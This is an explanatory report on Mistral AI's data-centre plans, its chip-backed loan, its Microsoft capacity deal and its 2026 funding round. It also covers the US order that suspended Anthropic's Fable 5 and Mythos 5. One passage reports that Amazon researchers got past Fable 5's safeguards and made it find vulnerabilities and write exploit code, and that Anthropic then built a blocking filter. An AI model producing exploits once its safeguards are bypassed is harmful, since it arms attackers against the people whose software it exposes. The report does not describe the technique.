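Mistral announced its cloud service, Mistral Compute, in June 2025, arguing that ownership of AI infrastructure should not be "restricted to two or three powerful companies".

The company gave more practical reasons a year later. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) says a new French site will give the company direct control over capacity, which reduces the risk of running short of computing power. W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* gives the same reason for the whole building programme and adds that some business customers want dedicated or private machines. Owning the chips also lets Mistral use them around the clock, and The Decoder describes a plan to serve customers during the day and train new models on the same chips at night. Large training runs usually last for weeks without a break,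 so night-time training probably suits smaller experiments better.

These reasons justify some data centres, but not obviously a gigawatt of them. According to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, where they use no Mistral chips. The plan makes sense at its full size only if Mistral also rents out computing power on a large scale. In *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), La Clé Publique considered Microsoft's promise to use that capacity more revealing than the €21 billion valuation, because a company founded as a model laboratory was starting to sell computing power.

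### The sites

AI data centres are usually measured by the electrical power they can supply, because power limits how many chips they can run. Mistral has named three sites.

| Site | Power | Chips | Opening | Owner or builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris | 44 MW | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | first chips in production since February 2026, the rest due by mid-2026 | Eclairion |
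| Les Ulis, south of Paris | 10 MW | not disclosed | due in the third quarter of 2026 | Digital Realty |
| Borlänge, Sweden | 23 MW | Nvidia Vera Rubin | due in 2027 | EcoDataCenter |
| Total | 77 MW | | | |
| Target for the end of 2027 | 200 MW | | | |
| Target for 2030 | up to 1,000 MW (1 GW) | | | |

Bruyères-le-Châtel is the main site and mostly does training. Mistral announced it in February 2025 with Eclairion, a French company that designs data centres for tightly packed chips. According to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the first racks of GB200 chips arrived in July 2025 and the newer GB300s in December. The GB200s were doing production work by February 2026, and the first outside customers came in March. Techzine described the training facility as operational in late May, while Nvidia wrote in June that Mistral was still building the 44 MW site, which could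 both be true if the data centre is opening in stages.

The published chip counts are harder to reconcile. Nvidia said Mistral's first deployment was 18,000 GB200 systems, already running, while the March loan was for 13,800 GB300s. A chip of this generation draws roughly 2 kW, including its share of the rest of the server. The two counts combined, 31,800 chips, would need about 64 MW, far more than the site has, while 18,000 would need about 36 MW. Most likely, Nvidia's 18,000 is the planned total for the site and includes the 13,800. Otherwise, some of the chips must be elsewhere.

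The 10 MW Les Ulis site is for inference only. Structure Research's *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026) identifies it as space on an existing campus run by Digital Realty, which rents out data-centre space, although Mistral announced the site in May as a new facility of its own.

Mistral is a tenant in Sweden too, and the data centres it calls its own are often other companies' buildings that house its chips. BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) reports that Mistral will lease capacity at Borlänge, where the two companies announced an investment of €1.2 billion ($1.42 billion; the headline gives the wrong currency). EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate the infrastructure, according to its release on Mynewsdesk, and the site will hold Vera Rubin chips, the generation after the GB300. The Decoder puts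 the site at 23 MW and adds that Mensch liked Sweden for its low-carbon and fairly cheap electricity.

The three sites total 77 MW, less than two-fifths of the 2027 target and under 8% of the 2030 target. Nvidia also lists Mistral as a partner in Campus AI, a planned group of French data centres built around a 1.4 GW facility. The other partners are Nvidia, Bpifrance and MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that newspapers had wrongly expected to invest in the 2025 round. Nvidia doesn't specify how much of the campus Mistral would use.

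Mensch told Euronews (2026) in September that the long-term plan was to "fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves". He added that the compute Mistral owns would "grow around 100%" in five years. He may have meant that the owned share of its computing would rise to around 100%. Taken literally, the figure is only a doubling, which would leave Mistral far short of a gigawatt.

### The $830 million loan

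On 30 March 2026 Mistral announced that it had borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to equip the Bruyères-le-Châtel data centre. The seven lenders were BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, Natixis, La Banque Postale, HSBC, the Japanese bank MUFG and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank and already a Mistral shareholder. The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026), citing Reuters, called this Mistral's first debt financing. That conflicts with the Financial Times' report that €132 million of the 2024 round was debt, unless "first" refers only to stand-alone loans.

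Mistral's law firm, Gide, says the loan has two parts, of about $720 million and €94 million. It says the money helps to buy the 13,800 GB300 chips and develop the site's computing capacity, so Mistral may have paid for some of the equipment itself. Linklaters, the banks' law firm, also mentions installation, operation and maintenance.

Linklaters calls the loan a "limited recourse financing", and the first in Europe for AI chips. In this kind of loan, the lender expects repayment from one project's income and assets and has only a restricted claim on the rest of the business, whereas an ordinary company loan lets the lender pursue everything the borrower owns. If the data centre failed, Mistral could lose the chips without necessarily losing the company. The banks could still get their money back if Mistral's models failed, provided other customers kept the chips in use.

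The parties did not publish the loan's interest rate, repayment period or collateral. When Mistral announced the loan, Laurent (2026) noted in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* that the company had not specified the terms. Lenders in this kind of deal normally take a claim on the equipment and on customers' payments, so the chips are very probably part of the collateral.

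Gide also writes that Mistral will make the site's capacity available "notably" to Nvidia. If Nvidia pays for it, payments from a very rich customer will support part of the banks' loan. Nvidia also sells Mistral the chips and owns shares in the company. This isn't improper, but Nvidia's payments would be weaker evidence of demand than revenue from an unrelated customer. Neither the price nor the amount of capacity is public.

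Banks do not share in the gains from a successful model, so they care more about what they could recover after a failure. A lender can resell a working chip or rent it out, but it has nothing to sell if a training run produces a disappointing model.

Chips are worse collateral than buildings because they age quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs, the return that investors require and the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. If the equipment lasts three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion, and if it lasts seven, it falls to $7 billion. A bank lending against chips therefore wants to be repaid quickly or to know in advance who will pay to use them.

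### What Microsoft agreed to

On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a "multibillion-dollar agreement" on AI infrastructure in Europe. Mistral would add thousands of Vera Rubin chips, and Microsoft committed to use part of the expanded capacity. Microsoft wanted this capacity for AI development and for its own cloud and AI services, according to the release's opening summary. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would be able to develop software using Mistral's data centres in France, according to Dastin's Reuters report, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*.

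The agreement also gave Mistral's models wider distribution. Azure had long carried some of them, and Microsoft now added Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, a model that reads documents, to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. It also added Medium 3.5 to Copilot Studio, where companies build their own assistants. Customers can run Mistral's open models on Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that runs on their own premises and can work without an outside connection. The two companies planned to sell jointly, pay for trial projects and offer Azure credits. Mistral's sales force is much smaller than Microsoft's, so this distribution could be worth a lot to it, but the companies gave no figure.

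Microsoft, already an investor in Mistral, took no new shares, as its president, Brad Smith, confirmed in a joint interview with Mensch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, interpreted this structure as a careful response to the European Union, which had earlier examined the companies' relationship on antitrust grounds. The structure also suited Mistral, because a customer contract brings in money without diluting its shareholders.

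The companies described Microsoft as a user of computing capacity, which is a weaker claim than the word "fund" in both of those headlines. They did not disclose whether Microsoft would pay a large sum in advance, which would help to build the data centre, or pay as the chips come into service, which would leave Mistral to find the construction money first. They also did not disclose the length of the contract, the sites involved or any right to cancel. According to AFP's report, carried by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Microsoft Strikes 'Multi-billion Dollar' Deal for Mistral's AI Computing Power* (2026), they specified neither the exact value nor the amount of computing power. Mensch declined to give Reuters specifics or to comment on the reported €3 billion round.

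The announcement's "multibillion" should mean at least $2 billion, which allows a rough estimate of the contract's scale. At Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, $2 billion would cover about 47 MW for five years. This assumes a five-year contract, American costs and no profit for Mistral; a ten-year contract would halve the capacity. Microsoft was mostly buying capacity that did not exist yet, since 47 MW is more than all of Bruyères-le-Châtel and the Vera Rubin chips in the agreement are newer than anything Mistral had installed there.

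### How a customer's promise becomes a loan

A bank will lend more against income that a customer has promised than against income that a company hopes for. Suppose Mistral wants to build a small data centre that could earn €100 million a year and would cost €20 million a year to run, leaving €80 million. As a safety margin, the bank requires this income to be at least 1.3 times the yearly loan payments, so the payments can be at most about €62 million. At 7% interest over five years, those payments would repay a loan of about €250 million.

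Without the contract, the bank can't be sure that anyone will rent the chips, so it assumes that only half the income will arrive. Running costs stay the same, which leaves €30 million a year, and the largest loan falls to about €95 million. All the numbers here are invented, but a data centre can generally borrow less without a contract, and the effect is large because running costs don't fall with income.

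This works only if the customer can pay, which is not much of a worry with Microsoft, and cannot easily get out of the contract. Construction delays are also a risk, since a customer will normally refuse to pay for a data centre that opens late.

Three weeks later, on 11 August, Mistral applied the same idea to other customers by introducing European Compute Units, which convert a multi-year commitment into access to computing that Mistral will build. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, describes them as a forward sale that gives Mistral "a demand signal it can finance against". The commitments last around five years with no early exit, according to Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief. The first five buyers were ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state investor Caisse des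 Dépôts. "Pre-sells 1GW" is too strong, because one gigawatt is the building target and Mistral published none of the amounts, so the five buyers may have taken a small part of it.

Stanciuc also objects that ASML is an investor in Mistral as well as a customer, so its order is weaker evidence of demand on the open market than an outsider's would be. The objection is right about demand, and it also applies to the state's money. It matters less to a bank, which mainly cares whether ASML has to pay.

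### Does the contract weaken Mistral's independence?

Mistral presents itself as a way for Europe to rely less on American technology companies, but it agreed to rent part of its European capacity to Microsoft, one of the largest. Mensch had argued in February, when he announced the Swedish project, that building data centres only for the American cloud giants does countries little good, The Decoder reported, citing the Financial Times.

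The objection has several parts, of unequal strength. Capacity is scarce, and a French hospital or ministry can't use chips that Microsoft is using. If Microsoft provides much of the income that supports Mistral's loans, Mistral will also find it hard to refuse Microsoft's terms at renewal. A European firm that reaches Mistral's data centre through Azure is still dealing with an American supplier, which is subject to American law. La Clé Publique adds that the critical chips come from an American supplier in any case.

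Smith answered that the partnership would "combine American and European technology" and give customers "continuous and assured access". Mensch answered that the two companies were closing Europe's infrastructure gap, and that Mistral had always aimed to keep organisations in control of their technology. Microsoft and Mistral point in particular to the disconnected option, in which a customer runs Mistral's models on machines with no link to either company.

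The disconnected option addresses the fear that a foreign government or supplier might switch a service off, because a model already installed on a customer's own machines keeps working. It does not address the other complaints, which are about who occupies Mistral's data centres. The best defence of the contract against those complaints is financial. Without a large, creditworthy tenant, Mistral might not be able to build the capacity at all, and Europe would lose even the share that Microsoft would not use. Mistral also stays the operator, which is a better position than renting from Microsoft.

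How convincing this is depends on Microsoft's share of the new capacity, which the companies have not published. If Microsoft takes a fifth, it is helping to pay for a European alternative, but if it takes four-fifths, Mistral has mostly built more capacity for Azure.

### What €3 billion can build

Dividing the $830 million March loan by the site's 44 MW gives a starting estimate for the cost of Mistral's plans, about $19 million per megawatt. This is too low because the loan was mainly for chips, while Eclairion built the data centre. Linklaters also describes the deal as bringing Mistral's capacity *to* 44 MW, which suggests that earlier chips already used part of the power. Laurent pointed out that Mistral had not stated what share of the 44 MW was for the new chips.

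At 2 kilowatts each, the 13,800 new chips would use about 28 megawatts. Dividing the loan by that gives $30 million per megawatt for computing equipment alone. This assumes the loan covered the full price of the equipment and little else. If Mistral also put in its own money, the cost was higher.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) is a good check on the estimate from the loan because it draws on large American data centres, not on Mistral. It puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land. The hardware cost is $30 million per megawatt, the same as the estimate from the loan. The match is partly luck, because the 2-kilowatt figure is rough.

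Epoch AI's yearly model suggests that $44 billion may be slightly high. In that model, each dollar of servers costs 24 cents a year and each dollar of buildings 13 cents. At those rates, $30 billion of servers and $14 billion of buildings would cost about $9 billion a year before electricity or staff, already above the model's total of $8.5 billion. Mistral's Swedish project suggests that the estimate may instead be low. It costs €1.2 billion for 23 MW, or about $62 million per megawatt, perhaps because Vera Rubin chips cost more or because the sum includes years of rent. The companies haven't broken it down. $44 million per megawatt is a reasonable middle figure for a complete data centre, but the actual cost could be well above or below it.

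The table shows how much capacity €3 billion could pay for. It rests on these assumptions:

- €1 is worth $1.15, as in the March loan, so €3 billion is about $3.45 billion.
- All of the money goes into data centres.
- The 1 GW target refers to the power of the computing equipment.
- When Mistral borrows, lenders supply either half or 70% of the cost. These shares are illustrative, and Mistral has not disclosed its own.
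- Prices stay where they are.

| | Cost per MW | €3 billion alone | Lenders supply half | Lenders supply 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | $44 million | 78 MW | 157 MW | 261 MW |
| Chips only, in rented buildings | $30 million | 115 MW | 230 MW | 383 MW |

On its own, €3 billion would pay for 8% to 12% of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. With heavy borrowing, it could fund about a quarter, or nearly two-fifths if Mistral rents every building. Renting would spread the cost of the buildings over later years.

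The second assumption is certainly too generous. The announcement of the round, published by StorageNewsletter as *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026), lists a major expansion of research among the uses of the money. If a third went to research and staff, every figure in the table would fall by a third. The third assumption could be too pessimistic. A data centre's total power, including cooling, is typically about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. If Mistral means total power, Epoch AI's typical cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt, and the second row of the table would apply to complete data centres.

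The 2027 target looks affordable on these figures. If Mistral has already arranged the money for its three named sites, it still has to fund another 123 MW to reach 200 MW. That would cost about €4.7 billion with buildings, or €3.2 billion for chips alone, and lenders could plausibly supply half of either amount. The €4 billion that Mistral announced in May for data centres in France and Sweden is in the same range. Spread over the full 200 MW, however, it comes to only about $23 million per megawatt, so somebody else would probably have to pay for part of the work.

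A full gigawatt would cost roughly €38 billion at $44 million per megawatt. Even if lenders supplied 70%, Mistral would have to find about €11.5 billion elsewhere, nearly four times what it raised in September. Some of that could come from profits, if Mistral is profitable by then, or from customers who pay in advance. Construction time is less of an obstacle, since the American sites that Epoch AI tracks took, or are expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from groundbreaking to a gigawatt. But the chips bought for Bruyères-le-Châtel in 2025 will be about five years old in 2030, and Mistral may have to start replacing them while it is still paying for the rest of its capacity.

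## The US limit on foreign access to Anthropic's models and the demand for a European supplier

Mistral's data centres will pay for themselves only if enough customers want a European supplier. On 12 June 2026, the day Bloomberg reported the funding talks, the US government gave customers a new reason to want one by barring foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Both models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

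### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order made no exception for allies, so it applied to a French bank just as it did to a Chinese one. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).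 It had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same.

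The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. The first comes from a 2018 law and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered all foreigners, not just those countries. It was also unclear whether Anthropic "exports" anything when someone abroad queries a model, because the user never receives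 the model itself. The department had advised companies for years that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. But lawsuits take months, and the models had gone offline the same day, so the limit's weak legal basis did little to protect anyone who depended on the models.

| Date | Event | Days after 12 June |
|---|---|---|
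| 12 June | Bloomberg reports Mistral's talks; the US issues its order | 0 |
| 26 June | The US lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 |
| 30 June | The US withdraws the order | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 19 |
| 22 July | The Financial Times reports Samsung's talks with Mistral | 40 |
| 8 September | Mistral's round closes | 88 |

To restore access to its models, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and promised the government expanded early access to future models. Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Noqta (2026). The head of the US export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. A single department could therefore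 quickly impose such controls again.

### Whether the order explains the €20 billion

The order cannot explain the June figure, because Bloomberg reported the figure first. The order reached Anthropic at 11:21 pm Paris time, or 2:21 pm US Pacific time. Search results date TNW's article about the Bloomberg report to 1:52 pm that day without giving a time zone, but even if that is Pacific time, the article appeared about half an hour before the order. Mistral and its investors must also have discussed a price before Bloomberg learned of it.

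The order could have raised the valuation afterwards, but the valuation rose little. On 22 July the Financial Times still put it at roughly €20 billion, according to the Reuters story on Euronext's site, and the final figure was at most about 5% higher. People outside the talks can't rule out that the order brought in more investors at the same price or kept nervous ones from leaving.

Investors had also heard Mensch's long-standing warnings about this risk, which the order made much easier to believe. At London Tech Week in 2025, he warned about American companies "having the keys" to their models, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*.

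By September the US limit was part of the case for investing in Mistral. Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, told Landauro and Howcroft that "there is politics involved in the access of these solutions" and that customers should not compromise their supply chain. He did not mention Anthropic, though Landauro and Howcroft did. Lepke and colleagues, explaining why EQT's fund had invested, wrote more directly that American export restrictions were "further reinforcing demand for sovereign AI solutions". Fable 5 had been back for ten weeks by then, so the investors were betting that customers would remember the episode or that it would happen again.

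Neither Bergqvist nor EQT put a number on the extra demand, and Mistral's forecasts don't show any. In May, Mensch told French lawmakers he was aiming for €1 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. Bergqvist's September forecast was lower, at $1 billion (about €860 million). The two figures may not use the same measure, and large organisations can take many months to sign a contract, but a rush of new customers over the summer should have raised the forecast.

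### Was Europe the target?

Many European politicians described the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that this was probably wrong. The US government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, and it seemed content when Americans lost access too. The order applied to foreigners because export controls do, and those were the strongest legal tool immediately available.

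This account of the motive is convincing, but Mistral's argument doesn't depend on the motive, since a customer in Lyon lost Fable 5 either way. If anything, a safety scare is more likely than a quarrel with Europe to cause future shutdowns, because researchers will keep finding ways around safeguards. Christakis also notes that European authorities would have come under pressure to act on a similar warning. Buying from a European company therefore doesn't remove the risk of government intervention, but the government is more likely to be one that European customers can vote out or take to court.

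### Mistral's four kinds of control

In its September announcement, Mistral defines sovereign AI as control over data, models, compute and systems in production. Some of these four kinds of control are much stronger than others.

The claim that data stays inside the customer's organisation is strong. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to send its documents to anyone. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate misuse, and admitted that this had "real costs for us with customers". Businesses with confidential data therefore had a reason to avoid Fable 5 even before the order. But any open-weight model offers the same protection, including the Chinese ones, and customers who use Mistral's cloud still have to trust an outside company.

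Mistral promises that customers can control and adapt its models. Nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers only had remote access to it. Customers may not be able to download later versions, however, since Mistral already keeps some models closed and could close more, or the French government could restrict exports. They would then have a model that still worked but slowly became outdated, a much milder problem than a shutdown with 90 minutes' notice because they would have time to find a replacement. Still, a company in Seoul or São Paulo would depend on the French government instead of the American one for access to new versions.

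A more serious objection is that Mistral's models were not as good as the ones that became unavailable. "Today, we do not yet own the best language models," Mensch wrote that same week. A hospital that wants to find security flaws in its software before attackers do gains little from a model that is always available but misses them. The Next Web also cites an Estonian study in which Mistral's top model ranked around 47th of 60 at filtering out Russian disinformation, a poor result for a company that sells to governments on grounds of security.

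The best reply, from AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), is that most work doesn't need the most capable model. Companies often choose cheaper Chinese models over the best American ones for this reason. But the same reasoning also works against Mistral, because it makes the June shutdown less alarming. Europeans could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 throughout, and those were also good enough for most purposes.

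Mistral promises that customers can fully control and audit their systems in production. Fable 5's return shows why this matters. The new filter blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sent them to Opus 4.8, so a settlement between Anthropic and the US government changed how customers' software behaved. A company that runs its own copy of a model can decide when to change versions and keep a complete record of what the model did.

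The customer can't tell from that record why the model did it, so "fully auditable" is an exaggeration. Full control also gives the customer more responsibility. When someone finds a dangerous flaw in Fable 5, Anthropic can fix it for everyone at once. Mistral can publish a corrected model, but each customer has to install it, and Mistral can't recall the copies already in circulation.

### American chips

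Compute is the weakest of the four. Mistral promises computing that is "private and predictable", but every chip it has named for its own data centres comes from Nvidia, whose exports depend on the US government.

As of April 2026, the US had not repealed a rule requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration had announced that it would stop enforcing the worldwide requirement, except for certain buyers and certain groups of countries, which include China and Russia but not France or Sweden. Mistral can buy its chips freely because the US government has decided not to enforce the rule, a decision it could reverse without a new law. The Biden administration's chip rule treated some European countries as less than full allies, putting much of eastern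 Europe in a lower tier than western Europe, according to AI Frontiers.

A ban on chips would hurt more slowly than the June order, because machines already running near Paris and in customers' own buildings would keep running. But Mistral would lose its ability to grow. La Clé Publique reports that Mistral has secured 96 MW at Campus AI's site in Fouju, south-east of Paris, for early 2028, more than its three earlier sites combined. Mistral would need more chips to use that power.

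La Clé Publique doesn't think this defeats the project. It defines technological sovereignty as keeping enough capacity and alternatives to have a choice, and argues that a country that imports chips is better placed than one that also rents nearly all its computing from foreign companies. This view is too generous for the near term, because Mistral's published plans include no comparable alternative to Nvidia, and Mensch's idea of designing its own chips had not gone beyond tests.

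Europe does have some leverage. AI Frontiers points out that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so the United States would risk retaliation if it cut off its allies. Two companies in that chain, ASML and Samsung, own shares in Mistral. But they and their governments probably wouldn't endanger their trade with the United States for Mistral's sake.

### American shareholders

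Mensch told the lawmakers in May that foreign investors held less than 30% of Mistral, according to French Tech Journal. He may have meant investors from outside Europe, since ASML alone held about 11%. American shareholders include Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Nvidia, and BlackRock joined in September.

The September round created at most 14% of Mistral's shares. Foreigners did not buy all of them, but if they had, and existing shareholders had sold nothing, the foreign stake would have risen from just under 30% to just under 40%. Foreign ownership matters less than the chips. The June order applied to Anthropic because it is an American company supplying its models to foreigners, and American minority shareholders don't put Mistral in the same position. A sale to an American company could, but the founders can block one for as long as they keep majority control.

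### What customers have done

The French state has gone furthest in turning to a European supplier. By 17 June, according to The Next Web, it had promised every civil servant an assistant that runs on Mistral's models, and Mistral had a five-year deal to bring AI into the country's nuclear operations. France was also dropping the American software company Palantir at its intelligence agency. Mistral supplies the French military too.

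These decisions show that some buyers care about control, but the order is very unlikely to have caused them, because a five-year nuclear contract takes longer than five days to negotiate. France is also an unusual customer, because its public investment bank owns shares in Mistral and politicians from several parties want the company to succeed. In May, France accounted for about 30% of Mistral's sales, and Europe as a whole for 75%.

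The private-sector evidence is more mixed. BNP Paribas was working with Mistral on bank security before the order. The August commitments to Mistral's computing capacity came two months after it, but two of the five buyers were ASML and a French state investor. Bergqvist said in September that growth was particularly strong in Asia and North America. Fear of American limits on foreigners might explain some of the Asian growth but can't explain much of the North American growth. Confidentiality and the ability to customise models are more likely reasons there.

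The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the European Commission said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty, but that EU leaders did not intend to confront Donald Trump over it at that week's G7 summit. Mathilde Velliet, a researcher at the French think tank Ifri, expected Mistral to gain "in the long run", according to Ifri's *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*. Her forecast seems right, since Mistral's customers sign contracts lasting years, which would also explain why so little of the gain was visible by September.

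## The round that closed in September 2026

Mistral closed the round 88 days after Bloomberg's report. In July, reporters identified two likely main investors, and both turned out to be among the three.

### From the talks to the closing

Sifted was the first to name a potential investor. Three people with direct knowledge told the publication that the Swedish investment firm EQT was in talks to lead or co-lead the round through the Scaleup Europe Fund, according to the start-up platform Vestbee. The European Union had launched the fund to invest large sums in growing technology companies.

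On 22 July the Financial Times reported that Samsung was also in talks. The Reuters story on Euronext's site gives both "hundreds of millions of euros" and a possible €1 billion. Leprince-Ringuet (2026), in *Samsung in talks to back Mistral’s Series D, say reports*, wrote "up to €1bn", so €1 billion was probably the top of the range. Her own source confirmed that Samsung was negotiating.

A round that included the Scaleup Europe Fund could not close before 4 August, when the European Commission completed the last legal steps to establish the fund (European Commission, *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments*, 2026). Diplomacy probably influenced the final date. On 8 September, Mensch and a Samsung executive exchanged their agreement at the Élysée Palace in front of the French and South Korean presidents, who were holding a summit. Han (2026), in *Samsung Leads 4.7 Trillion Won Investment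 in French AI Firm Mistral*, describes the signing as sudden and timed to coincide with the summit.

| | Reported in June and July | Announced in September |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | about €3 billion | €3 billion |
| Valuation | roughly €20 billion, not labelled pre-money or post-money | more than €21 billion post-money |
| Samsung | up to about €1 billion | lead investor, sum not disclosed |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | lead or co-lead, possibly its first investment | co-lead, its third investment |
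| PSG Equity | not mentioned | co-lead |

The reports were more accurate than those before Mistral's earlier rounds. In 2025 the final amount was double the first one reported, and newspapers twice named an investor that does not appear in the round. This time the amount did not change, and both investors named in July took part. The main error was about the order of the fund's investments, which has little to do with Mistral.

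### The price

Mistral's announcement gives only a lower limit for the valuation. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) is more exact, and it cites what Mensch told the radio station France Inter that morning. €21.3 billion fits "more than €21 billion" and is the best figure available. The difference hardly affects the results:

| | At €21 billion | At €21.3 billion |
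|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | €18 billion | €18.3 billion |
| New investors' share (€3 billion ÷ post-money) | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| Step-up on €11.7 billion | 1.54 | 1.56 |

An investor who bought shares in September 2025 had therefore gained about 55% on paper in a year. The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* gives a near-doubling because it compares the two post-money valuations. Much of the 55% gain may have come before the talks, since ASML's accounts implied that Mistral was worth about €15.6 billion at the end of 2025, and the new pre-money valuation was only 15% to 17% higher.

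The price per share rose by 6% to 8% over the summer if the €20 billion in the June report was post-money, and fell by roughly 10% if it was pre-money. According to The Decoder's July article *Samsung deepens its AI empire with a potential billion-euro stake*, Samsung's investment "would push" Mistral's valuation to around €20 billion. This suggests that the figure was post-money, but the wording is The Decoder's paraphrase of another newspaper's report.

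Either way, the valuation reported in June was off by no more than about a tenth, while the first valuations reported in 2024 and 2025 were a fifth and a quarter below the announced ones. Bloomberg's sources also had the amount right, even though they described the talks as early. One explanation is that Mistral set its terms before approaching most investors and then found enough who would accept them.

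### Three disagreements about the round

Newspapers and the companies described the round differently on three points.

Sources describe the round's leadership differently. Mistral names Samsung as the lead and the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity as co-leads. Landauro and Howcroft write that all three led it jointly. EQT's article mentions Samsung and EQT's own fund but not PSG. These versions are compatible, because "co-lead" has no fixed meaning and investors like to have the title. Samsung has the best claim to be the lead, since it invested the most, according to Journal du Net.

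Accounts also conflict on whether Samsung was a new shareholder. Landauro and Howcroft write that it invested for the first time, and Kim (2026), in *European AI Startup Mistral AI Raises KRW 4.7 Trillion*, counts it among the new investors. The Decoder, however, reports that Samsung had already invested through its venture arm in 2024. Both accounts can be right, because the venture arm is a separate unit that buys small stakes in start-ups, and Samsung Electronics itself did not buy shares until 2026. Mistral's announcement doesn't settle the question, since it lists Samsung neither among the new investors nor among the existing ones.

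Sources also disagree about what record the round set. Mistral calls it the largest equity fundraising "ever completed by a European technology company". Landauro and Howcroft limit the claim to privately owned companies, and Journal du Net limits it to money raised outside the stock market. These narrower claims are safer because they exclude public sales of new shares by listed companies, which sometimes raise much more than €3 billion. Loans don't count either, so Mistral's $830 million data-centre loan doesn't affect the record.

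Mistral describes its whole €3 billion as equity. Headline totals for other rounds can combine several kinds of money. For example, the Finnish satellite company ICEYE announced a €1 billion financing in the summer, but only €450 million of it was "primary", or money the company received for new shares, according to EQT (2026).

Even without the record, the round was very large for Europe. Tech.eu's *September 2026's top 10 European tech deals you need to know about* (2026) counted €15.8 billion of technology funding across 300 deals that month. Mistral's round equalled almost a fifth of that sum.

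### Why Samsung invested

Samsung is one of the world's largest makers of memory chips, and its first reported talks with Mistral in 2026 were about them. In early April, Mensch was in South Korea for a state visit by the French president and met Jeon Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip division, at the company's Hwaseong campus. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* cites industry sources who said the two discussed chip supply. One source thought Mistral wanted a reliable supplier while memory was scarce.

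AI processors need very fast memory because they read a model's parameters from it repeatedly while producing an answer. Slow memory leaves an expensive processor idle. Data-centre construction had raised demand for memory faster than manufacturers could increase supply. Leprince-Ringuet therefore thought Samsung's investment would give Mistral "a significant strategic asset", and she pointed out that Anthropic had taken money from Micron, an American memory maker, in June.

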